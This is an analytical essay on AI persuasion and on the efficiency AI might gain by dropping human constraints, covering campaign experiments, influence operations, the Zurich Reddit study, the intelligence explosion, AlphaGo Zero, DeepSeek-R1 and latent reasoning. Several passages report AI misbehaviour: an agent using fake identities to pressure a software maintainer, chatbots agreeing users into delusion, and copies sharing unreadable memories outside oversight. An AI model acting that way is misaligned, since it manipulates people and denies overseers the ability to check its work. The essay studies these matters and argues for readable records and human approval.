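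The number of people a campaign can reach also limits what more spending can achieve. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 new supporters. If Meta showed the paid advertisement to 130 million Americans, Chen and colleagues estimate that it would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, at a cost of about $4 million if prices did not rise. For comparison, a combined margin of about 43,000 votes in Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin decided the 2020 presidential election. A small average effect can therefore matter in a close race, but only if the campaign persuades enough voters in the decisive states, and the 57,000 votes would be spread over the whole country.

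### Does the lack of visible effects count against AI persuasion?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that leading models beat expert persuaders in studies, but argues that this has not carried over to the real world. Every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to these systems, so he argues that we should see them working, and he says there is no evidence that they do. His explanation, given in the subtitle of his original post, is that AIs can win a debate with people but can't make them listen.

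He treats persuasion as a guide to whether AI progress on tasks that are easy to check will extend to "fuzzy" tasks, where it is hard to tell whether an AI has done well. Many important tasks, including research, are fuzzy, and persuasion is one of the few for which we can compare test results with real-world events.

Simon had made a similar case in September 2026. He calls persuasiveness "the 'easy' part" and says the bottlenecks are getting someone's attention, which is difficult, and changing a view they already hold, which is harder still. Experiments support the second point, since likely Trump voters moved much less than people who had not thought much about an issue. The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, adds that people can decide whether to open themselves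 to persuasion at all. His earlier post *Language models are persuasive* argued that AI's real novelty is that it can hold ordinary persuasive conversations with huge numbers of people. That advantage depends entirely on people being willing to talk.

Other researchers doubt that persuasion can improve much, even with willing listeners. According to Huxiu, the sociologist Robb Willer told *Science* that people have studied persuasion for thousands of years and that we are probably closer to its upper limit than to its lower one. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan pointed out that every new communication technology has caused similar alarm, much of which proved exaggerated.

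One reply to Tadepalli is that a successful campaign might be almost impossible to detect. Suppose researchers compare people whom a campaign approached with people it left alone, and that individual opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points. For an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of δ points with the usual test, each group needs about this many people:

*n* = 15.7 × 30² / δ²

Researchers would need about a million people per group to detect the immediate effect of 0.12 points in the advertising example, and about 35 million to detect the lasting effect of 0.02 points. If they instead found people who had agreed to talk and randomly gave half of them a neutral chat, they would need only about 85 per group to detect an effect of 12.9 points and about 3,900 to detect one of 1.9 points.

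The lack of visible effects is little evidence on whether AI beats experts at persuading people who are already listening. It is much better evidence against stronger claims, such as that AI can bring almost anyone to almost any belief. If campaigns were using an AI that could do that, polls would show large and obvious shifts. Arguing that the effects are real but hard to detect also does little to support fears for democracy, because an effect that only shows up in a study of a million people is unlikely to decide anything except a very close election.

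It may also be too early to expect much evidence from outside the laboratory. The experiments in which AI beat experts began in October 2025, and Tadepalli published his argument two weeks after the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns need time to adopt new methods, as do researchers to study elections. This explanation will become less plausible with each election. Linch thinks people currently understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity.

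Linch also counts capturing attention and building relationships as forms of persuasion. By that definition, an AI that nobody listens to lacks an important part of the skill, though it may still be an excellent persuader by the narrower definition that most experiments use. Tadepalli's wider doubts about AI's ability at fuzzy tasks look reasonable if AI fails in the world because it can't handle the messy job of winning attention. But if it fails because people throw away all political messages, whoever writes them, we learn little from the failure about AI's ability in research.

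A final objection is that mass campaigns are the wrong place to look. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician who comes to depend on an AI adviser. With a single powerful target like this, reach and engagement are both close to 100%, and no opinion poll would detect the effect. Election results alone are therefore not enough to settle the question. But the theory cannot gain support from the lack of visible evidence it predicts, so it needs its own test, such as an audit of the advice that officials receive from AI and the decisions they then make.

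### What campaigns and propagandists have done

Texting voters is an obvious use for AI in elections because campaigns already have many voters' phone numbers. A campaign that let a model answer voters' texts in 2026 could count the replies, but replies are poor evidence of persuasion. If 2% of voters replied and most of those promised their vote by the end, they might have been supporters already. To measure whether the texts changed votes, the campaign would have to avoid texting a random part of its list and survey both groups later.

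There are two reasons to expect modest results. First, Chen and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments that found minimal persuasive effects from campaign contact in general elections, so an AI could be twice as persuasive as a human volunteer and still have almost no effect. Second, text messages are short, and AI lost its lead over expert debaters when researchers limited it to short messages at a human pace.

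More evidence exists on influence operations, which are organised and usually covert attempts to shape public opinion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rates them on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far content spreads. In Category One, the content stays within one community on one platform.

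| Operation | What Claude helped produce | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Istanbul technology company, targeting Malaysia | A voter-targeting system for all 222 constituencies and a network of about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
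| Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, invented personas and posts in several languages | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff contracts for a radio station | Four |

AI let one person do the work of a newsroom, but reach in these cases had little to do with how much the operators wrote. The French agency published nearly 9,000 articles, and Anthropic observed little engagement with most of them. The Russian operation spread further because it had a radio station that broadcast every day. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content. This fits Simon's argument that attention is the scarce resource.

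These reports could miss more successful operations because they leave out operators who escape notice or who run a freely available model on their own computers. Anthropic sees an operation while it is producing content, and in several cases stopped it before it could build an audience, so low reach partly reflects early detection. The Breakout Scale also measures how far content travels, not whether anyone believed it, so a Category Four broadcast may have changed fewer minds than a single conversation.

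OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also found that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. The company has since banned two groups of accounts that probably came from China (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). Another group promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). This looks like an attempt to build a source that people will trust, which skill in argument alone does not provide.

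Most of these operations used AI to write articles and posts, which is not the format in which it persuades best. One of Anthropic's cases came closer, with operators cloning a real activist's account and using it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. Even there, much of the influence would have come from the contacts' trust in the activist, however good the AI's arguments were.

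### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure AI persuasion among people who did not know they were in a study. They chose ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. For some comments, they first used another model to guess the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

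The researchers' draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. This is a striking result in a real setting, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The researchers randomly chose which kind of AI comment a post received, but they did not randomly assign posts to AI or human commenters. The human rate came from ordinary users of the forum, who may have written in haste or arrived late in a discussion. People who post there have asked to have their minds changed, so the AI had almost as little need to win their attention as it would in a laboratory. A delta records what someone was willing to say in public that day, and no later survey checked whether the change lasted.

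The accounts also used false identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. People give weight to personal experience, so the result reflects both the AI's skill in argument and the credibility of these identities. A human using the same false identities might have been equally persuasive.

The experiment was clearly unethical, because nobody had consented and the forum's rules required people to disclose comments written by AI. The university's ethics commission had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The forum's moderators complained when they learned of the experiment, which had already ended. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. As a result, the findings never went through peer review, and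 other researchers have good reason not to repeat the design. They could run a similar test on a forum whose members had agreed in advance that some comments might come from AI, but those members would probably be more suspicious.

### Pressure on one person

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described an AI agent that used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a program, but the maintainer refused.

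The case matters because one maintainer's decision can affect every computer that runs the software. People have used the same tactic successfully on the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Several apparently fake identities pressed the overworked maintainer to share control, and the newcomer who gained that control planted a back door, which a developer discovered in 2024.

The agent's attempt is evidence that AI systems sometimes try to manipulate people, but not that they are good at it. One refusal is too little to estimate how often such attempts fail. If the tactic worked on one maintainer in a hundred, an agent that contacted thousands could persuade some of them without unusual skill. Published cases may also make such agents look less successful than they are, because people who believe a fake identity don't know there is anything to report.

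### Delusion and attachment among heavy users

Some of the most dramatic reports involve people whom nobody set out to persuade. Journalists have described users who talked with a chatbot for days or weeks and became convinced that they had made a historic discovery or awakened a conscious being. If these accounts are accurate, people's beliefs can change far more after a long series of conversations than they do on average in experiments.

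In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. But some people in any group that large will develop psychosis, whether or not they use a chatbot. The estimate has no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have been well without ChatGPT. Illness or loneliness may also lead people to use a chatbot heavily. In a four-week trial of nearly 1,000 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, those who used a chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it.

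Even if chatbots cause some of these delusions, this is different from being able to persuade anyone of anything. In many of the reported cases, the user brought up the idea and the chatbot agreed and elaborated. Training on users' approval can encourage this, because people tend to like agreement. Strengthening a belief that a vulnerable person is drawn to does not show that a chatbot could lead that person, let alone most people, to a belief of its own choosing. A deliberate persuader could still exploit the effect by looking for people already inclined towards the belief it wanted to spread.

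Attachment bears more directly on persuasion because people already listen to an assistant they are attached to. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. These users plainly valued the model, but they might not take its advice on how to vote. Researchers could test whether attachment makes people easier to persuade by having consenting participants hear the same political argument from either an assistant they had used for months or an unfamiliar one.

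## Arguments about what AI could gain by dropping human constraints

Arguments for extreme efficiency usually start with a comparison between brains and computers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a machine could surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence does things that people in practice can't do. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the book, makes a similar distinction with a baker, who could improve by baking a cake faster, making more cakes or making better ones.

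### Faster thought

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs about 2 billion cycles a second, 10 million times as many. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, adds that nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, while computer components can communicate at the speed of light. The brain compensates by using a huge number of slow parts at once, but that doesn't help when each step of a problem needs the result of the one before. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second takes no more than about a hundred steps in a row.

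The ratio of 10 million overstates the machine's speed advantage, because a neuron does more when it fires than a processor does in one cycle. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, would be surprised if a chip needed well over a thousand transistor switches in a row to work out whether a neuron should fire. Each switch takes about 100 trillionths of a second, the figure used in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). A thousand switches would take a ten-millionth of a second, while a neuron takes five thousandths of a second, so the chip would still be 50,000 times faster.

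*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage from Bostrom about a simulated brain that runs at 10,000 times human speed and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is right, since four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of thinking. But a laboratory test that takes one day would seem to the simulated brain to last 27 years. Speed therefore helps most with work that requires only thought, such as a mathematical proof, and least with work that has to wait for cells to grow or customers to reply.

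Current models already have some of this speed advantage. The AI that beat expert debaters at persuasion wrote more than 500 times as fast as they did. But that figure covers only writing speed, and a model that needs many attempts to get something right loses part of the gain.

### Copies, shared memory and continuous work

Training a skilled person takes decades, and afterwards only one person has the skill. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which has the same title as his later book, Bostrom points out that every copy of a machine can start with all the knowledge of its predecessors.

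The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies this to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines Google running a million copies of its best engineers, or copying a small team that has worked well and assigning the copies to a thousand projects. The company would pay for the training once and spread the cost over all the copies, so it could afford to give each one several PhDs' worth of expertise. Patel is "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms would work.

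Training a model takes far more computation than using it once. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier whose training took about as much computation as labeling a billion pictures.

Patel writes that an extra copy of a top engineer "costs pennies", but this is true only of making the copy. Running it takes chips and electricity for as long as it works, and he accepts that computing power would be the limit. Copies also help less than speed on work that is hard to divide. *Superintelligence 5* compares ten people looking for one fact on the internet with one person who thinks ten times faster. The fast person finds it in a tenth of the time, while the group finds it only a little sooner than one person working at normal speed would. Copies of the same engineer may also all overlook the same flaw.

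Copies of an AI might also share what they learn without teaching each other. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that periodically pool their memories, so each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Patel expects copies to exchange internal numbers directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever".

By a rough calculation, a model could convey far more information by sending its internal state directly than by writing text. If it picks each piece of a word from 100,000 possibilities, that piece carries at most 17 bits. If its internal state consists of 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, sending the whole state conveys up to 128,000 bits, over 7,000 times as much. It's unclear how much of that would be useful. Bostrom also notes that direct transfer needs a standard format, so it wouldn't work between all machines. Even copies of one model might stop sharing a format as they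 learned different things.

Continuous work is the easiest of these gains to calculate. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so a machine that never rests can work 4.2 times as many hours. Hospitals and factories already run around the clock by employing people in shifts, so they would gain even less, mainly the time lost in handovers.

### Methods people would not choose

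An AI might also find ways of working that no person would think of. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, is the usual source for this argument. Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. For example, the computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for making discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

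DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

But chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can easily judge millions of attempts. Nobody can score a marketing plan or a cancer drug that way. Sutton's lesson is also compatible with learning from human examples. Large language models fit the lesson well because they use a general method and a lot of computation, yet they learn largely from text people wrote.

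Bostrom offers another reason to expect unfamiliar methods. People struggle with textbook geometry but recognise objects without effort, because the brain has specialised machinery for the massive amount of computation that vision takes. He suggests that a machine could have similar machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy.

### The steps that stay slow

Most jobs combine steps that AI can speed up with steps that it can't. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers that divide up their work, gives the effect on the whole job:

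*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the steps AI speeds up, *s* is how many times faster those steps become, and *S* is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 80 spent on analysis and programming and 20 on laboratory tests and approvals. If AI does the analysis and programming 50 times faster, that work takes 1.6 hours and the whole project takes 21.6, making it about 4.6 times faster. Even if the analysis and programming took no time, the tests and approvals would still take 20 hours, so the project could be at most 5 times faster.

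| Share of the time that AI speeds up | Those steps 10 times faster | Those steps 50 times faster | Those steps instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 14.5 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 33.6 times | 100 times |

The share is measured in time, not in number of tasks. If an AI takes over nine of a job's ten tasks but the tenth takes up most of the week, the job can't be done twice as fast.

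*Superintelligence 6*, another guide from the reading group, reports that the writer Kevin Kelly objects to predictions of very rapid progress. He thinks faster thought can't speed up progress very much, because slower processes will quickly become the bottleneck.

The reply is that AI may change the slow steps too. If it halved the remaining 20 hours, perhaps by running two tests at once, the project would take 11.6 hours and be 8.6 times faster than before. That would be a much bigger improvement than making the analysis instant. AI might also redesign the project, for instance by finding one test that does the work of five. When analysis takes almost no time, a laboratory can do much more of it before each experiment and so run fewer experiments.

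Amdahl's law therefore limits how much a particular process can be sped up, and the limit changes if the process does. It is still a useful check on large claims. For AI to make drug development a hundred times faster, every step that now takes more than 1% of the total time would have to be shortened or removed. A trial that follows patients for five years takes far more than 1%, and faster computing doesn't shorten the follow-up period.

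### How much room physics leaves

The brain runs on about 20 watts, but how much computation it does with that power is very uncertain. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. Some estimates he reviewed reach 10²⁰ by scaling up models of the retina to the whole brain.

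NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips lists 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That works out at about 0.6 trillionths of a joule per operation, assuming that the chips run at full capacity, which they rarely do in practice. Whether such a chip is more efficient than a brain depends entirely on which estimate of the brain is right:

| Operations per second to match one brain | Power the data centre would use for this | "Brains" the data centre could run |
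|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 watts | 16 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 625 watts | 160,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 62,500 watts | 1,600 |
| 10²¹ | 625 million watts | 0.16 |

The chips already use about a third as much energy as a brain on the lowest estimate, but about 3,000 times as much on the estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second. If each of Patel's million engineers needed 10¹⁵ operations per second, running them all would take about six of these data centres.

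The brain isn't a limit on what machines can do. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* points out that evolution had to make it run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, and a chip designer has neither problem. A more basic limit comes from Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information turns two possible states into one, and the disorder that the computer loses has to go into its surroundings as heat. The minimum amount of heat is:

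*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, this comes to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

An arithmetic operation erases many bits. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient designs now in use for multiplying two numbers of *n* bits erase about 8*n*² bits, or roughly 2,000 for 16-bit numbers. Real transistors also need a margin of safety. Ho and colleagues estimate that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum, and they add the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors. The result is a range of possible improvements, depending on how much of today's technology engineers keep:

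| | Energy per 16-bit operation (joules) | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin data centre | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | n/a |
| Central estimate of the limit for conventional chips | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 180 times |
| Landauer limit with current designs for multiplication | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about 100,000 times |
| Landauer limit if an operation erased only 16 bits | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 13 million times |

Ho and colleagues' estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. Even the last row isn't an absolute limit. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the only way around Landauer's principle is to use operations whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs, so that nothing is erased. This is possible in theory but needs very different hardware.

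Large gains in energy efficiency are therefore physically possible, though they wouldn't necessarily save much money. Ho and colleagues calculate that electricity for NVIDIA's older H100 chip cost about $3,000 over five years, while the chip itself cost $30,000. Free electricity would have cut the total by only 9%, which is Amdahl's law applied to cost instead of time. But if chips became much cheaper, the cost of electricity would limit how far the price of computation could fall, and Sutton's lesson relies on that price continuing to fall.

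We also can't predict from physical limits when any of this will happen. Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* estimated when computers would have enough raw power by combining an estimate of the brain's capacity with Moore's law, the observation that processors double in speed every year or two. Such dates are very imprecise because the brain's capacity is uncertain. Carlsmith's plausible range for it spans a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings, which would take about 13 years at one doubling every 12 months and about 20 years at one every 18 months.

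Powerful hardware alone isn't enough to match the brain. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, above the top of Carlsmith's range, but nobody had software that would make it do what a brain does. Carlsmith warned that creating such software might be very hard, and that his estimates didn't imply that AI would be as capable as the brain any time soon.

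### When AI improves AI

The most dramatic predictions involve an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Bostrom's 2009 essay describes a "seed AI" that designs a smarter version of itself, which then does the same, with each cycle faster than the last. He thought this might lead to radical superintelligence within weeks or even hours.

Feedback alone doesn't make each cycle faster, because research may get harder as the easy improvements run out. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that its capability means how much research it can do in a month on the same chips. The first doubling of capability takes 12 months. The AI now works twice as fast, so the second doubling also takes 12 months if it needs twice as much research as the first. It takes less time if it needs less than twice as much, and more time if it needs more. If each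 doubling needs *k* times as much research as the one before, then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *k*/2

Progress accelerates only if *k* is below 2. Economists usually express this condition using the returns to research effort, *r*, the number of times capability doubles when total research to date doubles. In this example *r* = ln 2 / ln *k*, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

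| Research needed, compared with the last doubling (*k*) | Returns to research (*r*) | Months for the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.7 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 2 times | 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 times | 0.6 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

The top row, like any series of ever-shorter doublings, can't continue forever, so we can use the condition to tell whether acceleration starts but not how far it goes.

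Scarce computing power makes the condition harder to meet. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips, and a company whose AI thinks twice as fast doesn't have twice as many chips. Suppose thinking and chips matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling the thinking with the same number of chips then multiplies output by only about 1.4, and progress accelerates only if *k* is below 1.4. With *k* = 1.5, the doublings would take 12, 12.7, 13.5 and 14.3 months, so progress would slow down, whereas it accelerated without the limit on chips.

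One reply is that better AI also uses chips more efficiently. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computation, the company can run twice as many experiments of that size. This helps if small experiments are a good guide to large models. But chips remain the bottleneck if researchers can learn what they need only by training the largest models, which keep growing. People who agree about how fast an AI can think may still disagree about an intelligence explosion because they disagree about how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

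Slow experiments cause a similar problem. If a training run lasts three months and each improvement has to wait for the previous run to finish, researchers can make only four improvements a year, however clever they are. They might run several experiments at once, stop the bad ones early or find ways to train faster, but all of these have limits. Any work that people continue to do also limits the speed of research. If humans still do a tenth of the research, measured by time, and don't speed up, the research as a whole can go at most ten times faster.

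Diminishing returns could also limit what AI gains. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter said he had measured scientific progress using four lists of important advances and found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, saying that scientists can't keep up with most of what others produce. If AI research worked the same way, adding a million AI researchers would achieve almost nothing.

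But those lists may be a poor measure, because a historian who picks about ten great discoveries for each decade will find ten no matter how many scientists there are. Another commenter, who worked on graphene, explained the slowdown in scientific progress differently. His first publishable experiment was simple, and each one after it was much harder, because he and others had already done the easy ones. He also doubted the apparent implication of the first commenter's figures, that science would progress as fast today if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

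His explanation suggests that *k* is well above 1, but it doesn't show whether *k* is above or below 2. Only measurements of AI research itself can settle that, and *k* may differ between kinds of AI research.

### Constraints that pay for themselves

Some human constraints make work more reliable, although they appear as drawbacks in all these arguments. Anonymous peer review, scientific journals and the norm against personal attacks each slow someone down, but in a 2009 essay Bostrom gives them as examples of things that make people collectively more intelligent.

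Removing a check can speed up an AI's work and still reduce its useful output. Suppose an AI carries out projects of 50 steps, and each step has a 2% chance of containing an error that ruins the project. Without checks, 36% of the projects succeed (0.98⁵⁰). If a review after each step catches and fixes nine errors in ten but doubles the time a project takes, the chance of an error surviving falls to 0.2% per step, and 90% of the projects succeed. In the time the AI would take to complete 100 projects without reviews, 36 of them successful, it would complete 50 with reviews, 45 of them successful.

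This comparison treats a failed project as worthless but harmless. The case for review would be stronger if failures did damage, such as deleting a customer's data, and weaker if the AI made far fewer errors. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, 95% of unchecked projects would succeed, and a review that doubled the time would cut output by nearly half.

AI could also do the reviewing, which would remove the delay but keep the check. This works well if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the worker. Two independent reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4%, while two copies that miss the same errors will still miss 20%. So a company of copies of one excellent employee, as in Patel's essay, would lose some of the protection that companies get from hiring people who think differently.

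Readable records also let people find out why a project failed, or notice while it is running that it is going wrong. If copies of an AI share their memories every hour without putting them into words, one copy's mistaken belief could reach all the others within the hour, and nobody could trace it by reading their messages. People who want to drop readable language therefore have to weigh the time saved in writing against the work of finding errors some other way.

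Having to put things into words may even improve an AI's thinking. Patel suggests in a footnote that AI systems might want to keep communicating in discrete symbols, though not necessarily those of a human language, because this forces them to compress a lot of information into an insight. If he is right, the constraint helps by requiring brevity, and readability to humans is a separate benefit that a company might give up. Experiments with latent reasoning can test part of this idea.

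Patel thinks even a fully automated firm would need the constraint of outside feedback. A company can plan very efficiently and still be wrong about what customers want, and profits and losses are a slow but unbiased way to find out. He also sees a danger to the firm's owners, because the AI running it would know everything about the business while the shareholders knew "roughly nothing". Requiring human-readable reports and human approval of decisions would slow such a firm down, but without them its owners would have little way of knowing whether it was still working for them.

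## Experiments that remove one human constraint at a time

Researchers can test some of these arguments by removing one constraint, keeping the rest of the system the same, and measuring what changes. Few experiments change only the constraint. A new method usually comes with a new design or extra training, which often accounts for part of the reported gain.

### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, dates from 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating strong human players, whereas this one started with random moves and knew only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training cycle with four steps:

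1. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search program uses those outputs to explore 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The result is a better set of move probabilities than the network's own.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself, choosing moves from the improved probabilities.
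4. Training adjusts the network so that its outputs come closer to the improved probabilities and to the actual winner. The next search then starts from a better network.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 TPUs (Google's specialised AI chips), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the technique was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That can't be the whole explanation for the 100–0 result, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Dropping human games doesn't explain the reduction in chips either, because AlphaGo Master, a later version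 of AlphaGo that did learn from human games, also ran on 4 TPUs.

Master is a better opponent for judging the effect of human data because it used much the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero. A larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11 after 40 days of training. The researchers also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to predict expert moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

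In Go, training without human examples seems to have had very few drawbacks. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to prefer some previously unknown variations. It was oddly slow to learn "ladders", long chases across the board that human players learn early on.

### Reasoning without worked solutions

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar approach with a large language model. Developers often teach a model to reason by having it imitate worked solutions, but DeepSeek skipped this stage for a model called R1-Zero. R1-Zero still relied heavily on human writing, because its starting point, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics.

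R1-Zero then learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. For each question, it wrote 16 answers. A program compared them with the known solution, or ran the code against tests, and also rewarded answers in the required format. The training signal for answer *i* was its reward relative to the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

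Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 while a wrong one gets 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the reasoning in the four right answers more likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so the method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

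R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Its training therefore saved people the labour of writing examples, but the model used more computation per question.

The 62-point jump shows the effect of reinforcement learning, not the benefit of leaving out examples. A better comparison for that is with DeepSeek's next model, R1. DeepSeek first trained R1 to imitate thousands of readable solutions, many of which R1-Zero had written and another model had tidied up, and then put it through reinforcement learning and further stages.

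| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after readable examples and a first round of reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Programming contests (percentile among humans) | 80.4 | 90.5 | 96.3 |
| Following instructions exactly | 46.6% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| General requests, with an AI judge | 24.7% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

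R1-Zero did best on the olympiad and nearly matched the finished R1 on the AIME. It did worse at programming contests, although a computer can check those answers too, and far worse at ordinary requests. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek used 101,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero and only 41,000 for R1.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To prevent this switching in R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. It tested the reward's effect on a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly, which DeepSeek accepted to make the reasoning easier to read.

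Other researchers have found that keeping a model's language consistent can hurt or help its reasoning. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that forcing a model to reason only in Chinese reduced its accuracy by 5.6 points on one set of mathematics problems, but improved it on questions like those in the Chinese college entrance examination. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that restricting reasoning to Latin or Chinese script improved performance by as much as 110%. So mixing languages probably isn't an efficient private shorthand that a model has to give up to be readable. A restriction seems to help when it keeps a model in the language it reasons best in.

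### Reasoning without words

In latent reasoning, a model reasons without words. Normally, a language model produces a long list of internal numbers at each step, converts it into a probability for every token it knows, picks one token and feeds only that token back in. Latent reasoning feeds the internal numbers back in directly. The best-known early version is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in December 2024. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the closest latent equivalent of written step-by-step reasoning. The hope is that when either algebra or geometry might solve a problem, the model could consider both at once, whereas a written sentence would commit it to one.

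Some of the strongest results from 2026 come from a hybrid. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaTER*, had models take some latent steps first and then write out the rest of their reasoning. If *h* is the list of internal numbers after one step, the input for the next is:

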